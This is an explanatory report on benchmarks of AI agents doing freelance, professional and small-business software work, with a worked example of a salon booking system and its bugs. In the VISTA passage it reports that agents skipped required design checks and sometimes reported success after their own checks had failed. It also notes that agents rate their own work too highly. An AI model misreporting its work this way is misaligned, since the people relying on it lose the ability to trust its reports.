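- **Inconsistencies (14.8%):** a house might look different in each picture of it.

Scale AI describes a project in which an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and generated two new ones, which looked amateurish and showed two different rings.

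A simple program could have caught some of these faults by trying to open each file or measuring a video's length, but it would have missed much of the poor quality. For instance, some web games worked but had graphics below a professional standard. A benchmark that tested only the games' rules would have wrongly passed them.

The successes were mostly in audio, images and writing. Agents made sound effects for a game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and wrote reports. They also did well at writing code for interactive charts.

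### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a public leaderboard of the results. The table shows some of its scores and the number of projects each percentage implies.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
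| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results date from July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this score covered only 218 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before evaluators could judge the rest. That works out to 35 successes, so Fable 5 seems to have succeeded on three of the remaining 22 projects.

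With 240 projects, chance could easily move Fable 5's score by four or five points either way. The rise from 2.5% is far too large to be explained by chance, but the order of the early agents means almost nothing, because Manus was only one project ahead of the next two.

Fable 5 still led the leaderboard in late July. The July scores don't cover newer models such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so 15.8% is probably too low for the best models now.

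### A second agent as critic

Part of the rise came from running the agents under better conditions. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had one hour to work and little of the software they needed. They could spend up to $30 on each project but spent an average of $2.34.

By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The agents worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including tools for 3D modelling, video and audio. They ran in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, plus a tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs.

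The Center for AI Safety also added a worker-critic loop, because agents tend to rate their own work too highly. When the worker agent finishes a version, a critic agent reviews it as a demanding client might, opening the files, taking screenshots and checking the work against the brief. The worker then makes corrections, and the loop repeats until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. No person gives feedback, so this is still one-shot generation, and a business could use the same method.

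The critic doesn't catch everything. One project called for a floor plan, realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it to notice this. Agents are still poor at that, and when the Center for AI Safety tried an agent as a judge, it passed far too much of the newer AI models' work.

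The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improved results, but hasn't published scores with and without it. Other comparisons give some idea of how much the set-up mattered. According to Brand and Burnham, Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% even though it already had a much longer time limit and more software, so those two changes can't explain much of the later rise. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had the full new set-up, yet Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's larger budget might explain some of that difference, but most of it is probably due to the model.

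If the critic would have helped the agents of 2025 too, their 2.5% score understated what they could do, and models have improved less than the scores suggest. Running an older model such as Opus 4.6 in the new set-up would show whether the critic helps older models too.

### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the Index's projects by how long the freelancers had taken, and found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time increased, although one would expect agents to fail more often on projects that take people longer.

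According to the Index paper, whether a model can do a project depends more on the kind of work than on how long it would take a person. Current models can't reliably transcribe a short piece of music, which a musician can do quickly. But they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons like METR's are therefore a poor fit for the Index.

Success could still fall with length within every category of work. The overall rate could look flat anyway if the long projects included more of the code and digital art that models are good at. There are also few successes. Fable 5 had 38, spread over several groups of projects, which may be too few to show a modest decline.

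### GDPval

Models do much better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that also relies on human judges (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished example of each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quotation as a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

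For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the model and the human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the first study, 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives results for other benchmarks of professional work, but not for GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval and found that it did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but took only about half as many steps per task.

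If two equally good experts tied on 20% of tasks, each would win 40% and score 60%, so a human expert wouldn't necessarily score 100%. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is well above 60%, and the other 15.1% of its work wasn't necessarily unusable.

Work that loses a comparison can also be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. The experts rated about 29% of it as bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. They judged another 23% to be better than the human's, and most of the rest to be acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so by this reckoning no more than about 18% of its work was unfit to use. On the Index, the same model succeeded on 1.7% of projects.

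Somebody still has to check the work, which takes much of the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109, while GPT-5 took under five minutes. With w at 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, only 11% less than the expert would need alone. The expert saves time only if w is above about 28%. If w rose to 85% and review time stayed the same, the total would fall to about 175 minutes. The calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

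### Why GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one and 6.3% on the other

The same model had very different success rates on two benchmarks judged by people, so most of the difference must come from the work and the conditions for doing it.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Mostly past freelance jobs | Tasks that experts wrote for the benchmark |
| Typical output | Video, images, audio, 3D models | Text, documents, spreadsheets, slides |
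| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5's score | 6.3% | 84.9% |

GDPval's instructions are detailed, often telling the model where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, struggling particularly to work out the missing context. Clients don't usually write such detailed instructions, so GDPval's scores probably overstate how well models would do on ordinary requests.

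Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* argues that this accounts for part of the gap, because the Index uses real, underspecified requests. This is only partly right, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that every project brief and its input files contained enough information to finish the project, and some briefs are long lists of requirements. But the briefs often leave matters of taste to the freelancer. For example, the brief for a set of earbud animations supplies pictures of the product and names the features to show, but the freelancer has to decide what a polished advertisement looks like.

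File types probably matter more. Models are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D objects than with text, and the Index consists largely of such work. Brand and Burnham add that agents have to use less capable software because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on their Linux desktops. In one of the early scaffolds, agents made videos with a separate Google model that had trouble showing text accurately, which counted against the agents.

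The researchers' choice of tasks widens the gap. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. By contrast, more than half of GDPval's tasks are research-based, and many end in a written document. As with the chart-making task that Epoch AI dropped, leaving out work that models do well lowers the score, so 15.8% does not estimate the share of all freelance work that Fable 5 could do.

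Different project lengths are a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but the flat results on the Index suggest that shortening its projects wouldn't raise scores much.

Better checking helps on both benchmarks. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images, look at each page and fix any errors. They also let it produce four versions and had a model choose the best. Together with some other small changes, this raised its win rate by about five points. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell from 86% to 64%.

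### Comparing a coding score with the Index

Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to gmagazine, and 15.8% on the Index. It would be easy to conclude that automated tests exaggerate its ability by 64 points. But the difference has two parts:

test score − Index score = (test score − acceptance rate for the same code) + (acceptance rate for the code − Index score)

Only the first part is error due to the tests. The second comes from the difference between repairing code and making animations, floor plans or music. The two scores are equally compatible with different splits between these parts. If maintainers would accept Fable 5's code on 70% of the tasks, the tests account for 10 points and the change of work for 54. If they would accept it on 30%, the figures are 50 and 14.

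A gap this large can occur without a change of grader. GPT-5.5's scores on GDPval and the Index, which both depend on human judgement, are 79 points apart. Scores from automated grading also vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 17.4% for Fable 5 on Zapier's AutomationBench, which is graded entirely by a program. That is close to Fable 5's score on the Index and almost 63 points below its score on SWE-Bench Pro.

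The Index's software and data projects would make a fairer comparison. They include web development, game development, data analysis and data extraction, but Mazeika and colleagues don't report scores by category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a web visualization, and they consider simple projects of that kind well within the ability of current agents. But they also found that agents often failed to check and correct their own work in web and game development, where somebody has to use the product to see what is wrong.

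Even separate scores for these projects would provide little evidence of how well models can build much of the software a small business needs. The Index has no mobile or desktop applications. Its creators also excluded back-end development (work on the part of a system that stores records and processes orders out of the user's sight) because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser.

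## Why small-business software made from one prompt has bugs

Much of the software a small business needs involves the kind of back-end work that the Remote Labor Index leaves out. A hair salon's booking system, for example, has simple pages, but the program behind them has to keep a calendar that several people change at once, take payments and store clients' personal details.

Suppose the owner of a salon in Leeds types this into a coding agent:

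> I'd like my clients to book online. They should pick a stylist and a time and pay a £10 deposit. I need to be able to set the staff rota, and clients should get an email reminder the day before. Please make it look smart.

In under an hour, an agent can turn one prompt into software that looks right. In this one-shot generation, the agent may test and revise its own work, but the business owner answers no questions and sees nothing until the agent delivers the finished product.

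### What the request leaves open

The one-paragraph prompt leaves open many decisions about how the program should work. The agent can't ask the user about them, so it picks whatever is most common or easiest to build.

| Question | A plausible guess | What this salon does |
|---|---|---|
| How late can a client cancel? | 24 hours before | 48 hours before, with some leeway for regulars |
| What happens to the deposit? | The client gets it back | It goes towards the next appointment |
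| How long is an appointment? | One hour | 45 minutes for a cut, two and a half hours for a colour |
| Which time zone does the program use? | UTC, the standard time on most servers | UK time, which is an hour ahead of UTC in summer |
| What if a stylist is ill? | The owner deletes the shift and the bookings stay | Somebody rings the clients and offers another stylist |
| Who can see clients' phone numbers? | All staff | Only the owner, because a stylist who left took clients with her |

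Each of these guesses is reasonable, and another salon might be happy with all of them. But an agent that has to make 20 such decisions is unlikely to get them all right, even if it usually guesses well.

The agent then writes tests for the rule it chose, that clients can cancel up to 24 hours ahead. One test cancels 25 hours ahead and checks that the client gets a refund, and another cancels 23 hours ahead and checks that the client doesn't. Both pass because the agent wrote the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding, as with the invoice that charged VAT before the discount.

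The reminder emails have a fault that the owner would recognize at once, but it won't appear until the clocks go forward in March. When a client books, the browser converts the time to UTC before storing it. The website converts it back, but the reminder email prints it as stored. In January, local time and UTC are the same, so the test passes. From the last Sunday in March, a client who has booked for 10:00 gets a reminder for 9:00.

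The agent correctly reports that every test passes. The owner clicks through the pages, makes a trial booking and puts the link on the salon's website.

### Two clients, one appointment

The agent's booking function looks something like this:

```python
def book(client, stylist, start):
    if is_free(stylist, start):
        take_deposit(client, 10)
        save_booking(client, stylist, start)
        send_confirmation(client)
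    else:
        show_message("Sorry, that time has gone.")
```

The agent wrote a test for double booking. The test books a stylist called Maya for Saturday at 10:00, then tries to book the same appointment for a second client. The software rejects the second booking with an apology, and the test passes.

On Thursday evening, two real clients want that appointment.

| Time | Anna | Ben | Saved in the diary |
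|---|---|---|---|
| 19:02:00 | Picks Maya at 10:00, which is free | | Nobody |
| 19:02:30 | Types in her card number | Picks Maya at 10:00, which is still free | Nobody |
| 19:03:10 | Pays, and the program saves her booking | Types in his card number | Anna |
| 19:03:50 | | Pays, and the program saves his booking | Anna and Ben |

The program checks Ben's slot before it has saved Anna's booking, and it never checks again. Both clients get a confirmation and a reminder, and both turn up on Saturday. One of them goes home without a haircut and wants the £10 back, but the program has no button to refund a client the salon has turned away.

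The agent's test couldn't reveal this, because it finished the first booking before starting the second.

Programmers call this fault a race condition. The usual repair is to have the database refuse a second booking for the same stylist and start time. But by the time the database refuses Ben's booking, the program has already taken his deposit, so it should hold the slot before asking for payment and release it if no payment arrives within, say, ten minutes. A rule about start times would also let someone book Maya for a cut at 11:00 when she has a colour from 10:00 to 12:30, so the program has to compare whole appointments. Yet a ban on all overlaps would block the quick trims Maya often fits into the 40 minutes she has free while a colour develops.

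How often would clients collide? Suppose they take two minutes to pay, the salon gets 20 online bookings spread over eight hours, and any two clients have a 1 in 20 chance of wanting the same appointment. Twenty clients make 190 pairs, and about 1 pair in 120 will book within two minutes of each other:

190 × 1/120 × 1/20 ≈ 0.08 double bookings a day

That is about one every 13 working days. The owner could easily try the system for a week and see nothing wrong.

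### Which bugs need the owner's answers

Better models would help with some of these bugs much more than others.

| Cause | Example at the salon | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | The program refunds deposits that the owner wants to carry over | The owner's answer |
| Interacting features | Booking and payment each work, but together they allow double booking | A stronger model |
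| Outside services | A client pays, then closes the page before the program records it | A stronger model, plus a trial with the live service |
| Real data | The old client list has two Sarah Joneses and phone numbers without their first zero | A copy of the real list |
| Security | A client changes a number in the web address and sees someone else's booking | A stronger model, once the owner has decided who may see what |
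| Later changes | The owner opens a second salon, and the rota assumes there is only one | Partly a stronger model, since nobody foresees every change |

A good enough model should prevent double bookings and hold a slot during payment without asking, because the first need is obvious and the second is standard practice. But no model can work out this salon's cancellation policy from a prompt that doesn't mention it. For details like this, it can only choose sensible defaults, make them easy to change and list them when it delivers the product.

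Benchmark designers need briefs that tests can grade fairly, so they fill in most of the missing requirements. Most of the remaining failures are ones that a stronger model could avoid by itself.

### Testing finished applications in a browser

The benchmark closest to the salon owner's request is *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. "Vibe coding" means describing software in ordinary language and letting an agent write it, usually without reading the code. The benchmark has 100 briefs for web applications, including a habit tracker, a service for reserving parking spaces and a tool for approving purchases. GPT-5 drafted the briefs and product managers edited them.

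The agent gets one brief and up to five hours to build an application. It has a command line, a browser, a database, and test versions of an email server and the payment service Stripe. When it finishes, a second agent opens the application in a browser and follows a set of scripts, clicking and typing as a user would. In one script for Zeeter, a small social network, the second agent signs up two members, has the second member follow the first, and checks that the first gets a notification. An application's score is the share of its scripts that pass, and a model's score is the average over 50 applications.

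In early 2026, the best of 16 models on Vibe Code Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%, according to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 41 minutes and $22 per application.

The true improvement is probably larger than those 22 points, because a script used to pass if 90% of its steps worked, and since November every step has had to work. When Vals AI applied the new rule to applications the models had already built, all the scores fell. Even so, 38 of the 53 models on the leaderboard now beat the best score from early 2026. The Chinese company MiniMax went from 14.9% with one model to 76.4% with a later one.

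An application has nine or ten scripts on average, so at a score of 83.5%, one or two of them would typically fail. But failures cluster, because a single fault, such as a broken login, can make nearly every script fail. Among applications by the five best models in the original study, 8.8% passed every script and 12.8% passed none, although all of them started up. Both results would be very rare if scripts failed at random.

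Tran and colleagues also sorted the failures of all 16 models by type. In 46.7% of them, the agent left out a feature that the brief asked for. Another 20.4% were problems with signing up, logging in or getting the right permissions. Evidently, many of the agents' mistakes were not caused by unanswered questions.

Only 1.9% of failures involved wrong data or faulty back-end logic, the category double booking would fall into. That low figure offers the salon owner little reassurance, because the scripts were unlikely to catch double booking. The testing agent works through each script one step at a time in a single browser session, and Zeeter's brief requires that this be possible. The salon's booking function would pass any such script.

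### Payments and emails

The salon needs deposits and reminders, a combination that was hard for the models of early 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of test scripts for applications that used no outside service, but only 30% for those that needed both Stripe and email. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 64% to 42%. Only seven applications needed both services, and they may also have been more complicated in other ways, so the drop only roughly measures how hard it is to connect outside services.

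The benchmark's instructions also made payments easier than in real life. After a client pays on Stripe's page, the salon's program can confirm the payment by checking with Stripe when the client's browser returns to the salon's site, or by waiting for a message that Stripe sends directly to the salon's server. Tran and colleagues told agents to use the first method, because it works reliably on a test computer. At a real salon, a client might pay on a phone and close the page before returning. Stripe would then have the £10 while the diary still showed the appointment as unpaid or free, and test scripts that returned to the site as expected would pass without revealing the bug.

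Emails went to a dummy server that catches every message, whatever its address. This setup shows whether the program sends reminders, but not whether they end up in clients' spam folders.

The agents also made up their own sample data. An agent that invents ten clients will probably give them ten different names and ten complete phone numbers, so it won't see how its program handles two clients with the same name or a client with an incomplete phone number.

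These gaps are reasonable in a benchmark that has to run thousands of scripts safely and repeatably. The instructions require only that the application run in a preview, not that it be ready for real use. A business that puts the same application online needs more from it than the benchmark required.

### Would a complete brief remove the bugs?

One way to test whether vague requests cause the bugs is to give agents a brief that answers every question. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) does almost exactly that by giving agents a working program and its documentation and asking them to write new code that behaves the same way. Agents can run the original to see what should happen in unusual cases.

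None of the nine models in *ProgramBench* fully reproduced any of the 200 programs. The best model passed 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs, or about six. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), GPT-5.5 became the first model to complete a program a week after the benchmark's launch. Both results are from the first half of 2026, before GPT-6.

The result shows that complete information isn't enough when the program is large. It is weak evidence of how well an agent would build a salon's booking system from a complete brief, because that system is far simpler than many of these programs. They include FFmpeg, a video converter, and SQLite, a database developed over decades.

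Two other studies used smaller open-source programs as references. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 38 Python projects, and the CLI-Tool-Bench paper (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 94 command-line tools, which people run by typing commands.

| Study | What the agent or model received | How the researchers graded the result | Best score in the study |
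|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | A brief of under a page that covers every tested feature | An agent follows scripts in a browser | 61.8% of scripts |
| Pan and colleagues | A short requirement and the names of the parts that the tests use | Tests that the original project passes | 43.9% of tests |
| Hu and colleagues | A description, the full help text and an example of every type of command | Comparison with the original tool's output and files | 43.8% of tests |
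| Yang and colleagues | The working program and its documentation | Comparison with the original program's behaviour | No program fully reproduced |

All four gave more information than the salon owner did. Vals AI says its briefs are longer than a typical vibe-coding request and should let independent developers each build an application that passes every test. Nobody could do that from the salon owner's paragraph, because two good developers would choose different cancellation rules.

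Limited evidence suggests that better briefs help. Hu and colleagues found that scores fell from 32.7% on the smallest tools to 25.1% on medium-sized ones, then rose to 28.9% on the largest. The documentation for the largest tools was nearly three times as long as that for the smallest, and the researchers suggest that this partly made up for the tools' size. They didn't test this explanation by shortening the documentation.

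When Pan and colleagues clarified the requirements, GPT-5.2's score rose from 41.8% to 49.7%. But it rose to 49.2% when they only paraphrased the requirements, so the gain may have had little to do with clarity. GDPval provides better evidence that fuller instructions help, because GPT-5 did worse there after researchers cut the instructions by more than half.

### Good work that these tests reject

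Comparing a new program's output with an existing program's can also fail good work. A strict comparison would count "Sat 10am" and "Saturday 10:00" as different, though the salon owner wouldn't mind which one the program wrote. Across Hu and colleagues' seven models, an average of 23.5% of outputs matched the original program's exactly, while 29.6% gave the same information according to a model judge.

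Pan and colleagues found a larger effect in one project, a library for hiding messages in pictures. GPT-5.2 scored 17% when the requirement didn't give the names the tests would use, and 67% when it did. Most of the extra failures came from mismatched names, not from code that did the wrong thing, so the researchers supplied the names for every project.

The study's main result, that none of 16 models scored above 45%, also comes from unusually hard conditions. Each model had to write a whole project in a single pass, without running any of it. That test is useful for comparing models, but hardly anyone would build a booking system that way. The models included some old ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a late-2026 agent can do with a command line and an hour to work.

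### What agents gain by testing their own work

Agents that try out their applications before submitting them tend to do better. Across the 16 models in Tran and colleagues' study, a model's score had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of times it used the browser while building an application, but only 0.09 with the number of edits it made. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26 times per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it nine times and scored 37.9%.

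A correlation across 16 models can't show that testing caused the higher scores, because stronger models might both test more and write better code. But Hu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often submitted its first version without checking that the code would compile. More than half of its tools couldn't be installed, and it scored 10.6% overall. Kimi K2.5, which checked its work much more, scored 43.8%.

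The order of these two models was reversed on Vibe Code Bench, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.5% and Kimi K2.5 scored 17.5%. Differences in the tasks may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that Tran and colleagues' instructions told agents, partly in capital letters, to build, start and test the application before submitting it. If so, an owner could get a much better product by adding a sentence to the request.

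Agents don't always follow instructions to check their work. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 agent systems complete designs for web and phone applications and told them to check each page against the design. In 73.0% of runs, the agent skipped that check. In 44.5%, it never opened the pictures of the design, and in 8.3%, it reported success after one of its own checks had failed.

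The applications looked better than they worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the web applications averaged 0.64 for having the right controls in the right places and 0.54 for whether those controls did what they should. GPT-6 Astra scored highest for placement, at 0.76, but only 0.51 for behaviour. An owner who asks for a smart-looking page and judges it by appearance could easily accept one with buttons that don't work.

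Guo and colleagues found at least one unresponsive control in 90.1% of the web applications they audited, but this figure is less informative than it looks because the applications have about 325 marked controls on average. Even if 99% of controls worked, an application with 300 of them would almost certainly have an unresponsive one. The automatic check also agreed with human judgement only 88% of the time, so some of the controls it reported as unresponsive probably worked.

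A model can't find every bug by testing its own software, however much testing it does. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write tests for its own project and use them to make one round of repairs. Its score fell from 41.8% to 37.7%. They suggest that the repairs introduced new faults because the tests' coverage of the requirements was incomplete or biased. An agent that worked over many rounds and used a browser would probably do better. It could find the one-hour error in the reminders by setting the clock to July, and the double booking by sending two requests at once. But it still couldn't discover that the owner wants to keep the deposits.

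### Security

A trial period helps least with security faults, because owners can't be expected to notice them by using the product. A salon owner will hear about a wrong reminder from the client who got it, but may never find out that a stranger has downloaded the client list.

The browser scripts in Vibe Code Bench are much more likely to expose an access rule that is too strict than one that is too loose, because an overly strict rule makes an ordinary action fail. Among the failures that Tran and colleagues sorted, 14.8% came from a rule that stopped users from doing something they should have been able to do. Often the agent had misconfigured the database's rules about who can read or change which records. One Zeeter script checks that guests can't like or comment on posts, but it does so through the page, and an attacker can send requests straight to the server.

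Tran and colleagues didn't measure security, and they list this as one of the study's limitations. Vals AI has put several models' versions of Zeeter online for anyone to try, and warns users not to enter sensitive data or reuse a password.

Pan and colleagues scored security by running a scanner over the code and comparing the number of high-risk warnings with the number for the original project. Standard models averaged 87%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97% even though it passed only 30% of the functional tests. A program that leaves out half its features may get fewer warnings because it contains less code to flag. Scanners also can't detect that a stylist shouldn't see the clients' phone numbers, since that rule depends on the salon.

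Attacking the finished program is a better test. In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark of 392 back-end programming tasks, Vero, Mündler and colleagues tried known types of attack on models' code. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that had passed their functional tests, which shows how much those tests can miss. The best model at the time was OpenAI's o1, so the share may be quite different now.

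### Repairs and later changes

Bugs in the first version matter less if the owner can get them fixed for a few pounds. If the owner tells a good agent that the reminders are off by an hour, it will probably find the cause. In the UserSWE experiment, agents resolved far more tasks once a simulated user had told them what was still wrong.

That user always knew what was wrong, but the salon owner may not. The owner knows the cancellation policy, so the first few complaints should supply most of the missing requirements. But the owner would learn of the double booking only after two clients had arrived, and might blame the staff instead of the software. Repairs work best for faults that are easy to see, happen often and cost little, like a wrong refund of £10.

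Software that an owner keeps changing also tends to get harder to change. Hu and colleagues found that models usually put a whole tool into one to three files, while human programmers divided theirs into more parts. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern. Using so few files does no harm at first, and may even help the agent keep track of its work, but it can make later changes more likely to break something else.

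SlopCodeBench tests this by having an agent extend its own program in stages as new requirements arrive. On the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a company that makes data and evaluations for AI, GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69% of stages, all the new tests at 32%, and all the new and earlier tests at 16%. So at about half of the stages where all the new tests passed, at least one earlier test failed. When the salon opens its second branch, the owner should check the deposits and reminders again as well as the new rota.

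### Software with bugs can still be useful

A business that misses phone calls can be better off with a booking system even if the system has several bugs. *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes usable products from correct ones. Agents built 111 browser games from detailed specifications. An evaluating agent then played each game and rated it excellent if it reliably met all the main requirements, usable if the main game worked but had lesser defects, and unusable otherwise. The best system's games were at least usable 76.9% of the time and excellent 20.2% of the time.

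A small business might accept a merely usable page for its opening hours, but not for taking payments. The same defect rate can be trivial in one product and expensive in another, so an owner can't tell from a single benchmark score whether to rely on software made from one prompt.

Scores on Vibe Code Bench have risen quickly, which is the strongest reason to think the problem is temporary. Most of the failures in early 2026 were missing features and broken logins, which an agent can fix without asking the owner anything, and the best models now make far fewer mistakes overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can score 74.6% for 58 cents an application. At that price, an owner could have an agent build three versions and pick the one closest to what they want. The remaining bugs will increasingly be ones that a browser script can't detect or that depend on decisions only the owner can make, and a rising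 score is poor evidence about either kind.

Field evidence from small firms is scarce. Chen and Stratton's records come from companies whose programmers review each other's code, and the studies of pull requests cover projects with maintainers. A salon has neither programmers nor maintainers. To find out how its owner would fare, researchers would need to follow a few hundred small businesses for a year and count lost bookings, refunds, data leaks and hours of repair work. They should also include businesses that pay for a standard booking service, because that is the owner's real alternative and thousands of other salons have already found many of its bugs.

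## Reliability over repeated runs and unseen cases

Most benchmarks measure whether an agent can complete a task at all. Reliability means succeeding every time, coping when conditions change, and noticing and reporting errors. For example, a salon's booking system has to work for every client, including those with requests nobody tested. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high.

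### Ten attempts at a job

Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing a job each time it tries. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so a failure on one makes failure on the next no more likely. Then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k attempts = pᵏ

Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and makes ten attempts, they come out very differently:

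1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 100%

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The 35% comes from multiplying the chances of success on each of ten jobs, just as the chance of meeting every essential criterion in a brief comes from multiplying the chances for each of ten parts of one job.

For a business that wants a draft advertisement, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success, because the business can ask for ten drafts and use the best. An agent that writes a good advertisement only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good advertisement in ten tries. It also helps if the drafts differ. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but not much use.

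A business that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll needs to know how likely the agent is to get every payroll right, because nine correct payrolls don't make up for underpaying staff in the tenth month. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten right, the agent would have to get each one right about 99% of the time.

The chance that an agent succeeds at least once in several runs is only useful if somebody can recognize the success. A business owner can see which of ten advertisements looks good, but has to redo the sums to find out which of ten payrolls is correct. Running the agent ten times each month and picking the best payroll therefore wouldn't make its payroll work reliable.

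### How consistent agents are

In 2024, τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, already measured consistency by success in all k attempts at a task. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, have since studied consistency more broadly in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that an audit had found faulty, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistant work such as looking things up online and handling files.

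In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, each agent tried every task five times. Its consistency on a task was (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula is meant to separate consistency from ability. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scores 0.80 for consistency because it usually fails.

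Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small improvements in reliability. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

That conclusion can easily mislead a business, because a small rise in the consistency score can accompany a large rise in the chance of succeeding every time. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* provide an example. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their results.

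| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks completed five times out of five, if every attempt had the same independent chance | 8% | 32% |
| Tasks completed five times out of five, given the consistency score | 35–54% | 58–74% |

The last row follows from the scoring formula. A task loses 0.64 of a point if the model succeeds on one or four of its five attempts, and 0.96 if it succeeds on two or three. GPT-5.5's average loss of 0.171 therefore means that it had mixed results on 18–27% of tasks. Given its accuracy, it succeeded on all five attempts on 58–74% of tasks. Its consistency score was only 0.034 higher than GPT-5.2's, but it completed far more tasks on all five attempts. These ranges are rough because there were only 26 tasks, so each one counts for almost 4 percentage points.

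The table also shows that attempts at the same task can be far from independent. The agent nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails others, so multiplying its average accuracy across runs understates its reliability. The same pattern makes second attempts less useful. Judging by its scores, when GPT-5.5 failed a task, another attempt at the same task also failed about three times in four, compared with about one time in five if attempts were independent.

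A firm whose payroll hardly changes would therefore probably find that an agent calculates it correctly either almost every month or almost never. The firm could learn which by running a trial for a few months and having someone check the results.

Agents seem to be less consistent on open-ended work. GPT-5.5 has an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. These scores also depend on whether the agent took similar steps and used similar resources each time, which may not matter to a client. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more rigid structure makes consistency easier, although the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

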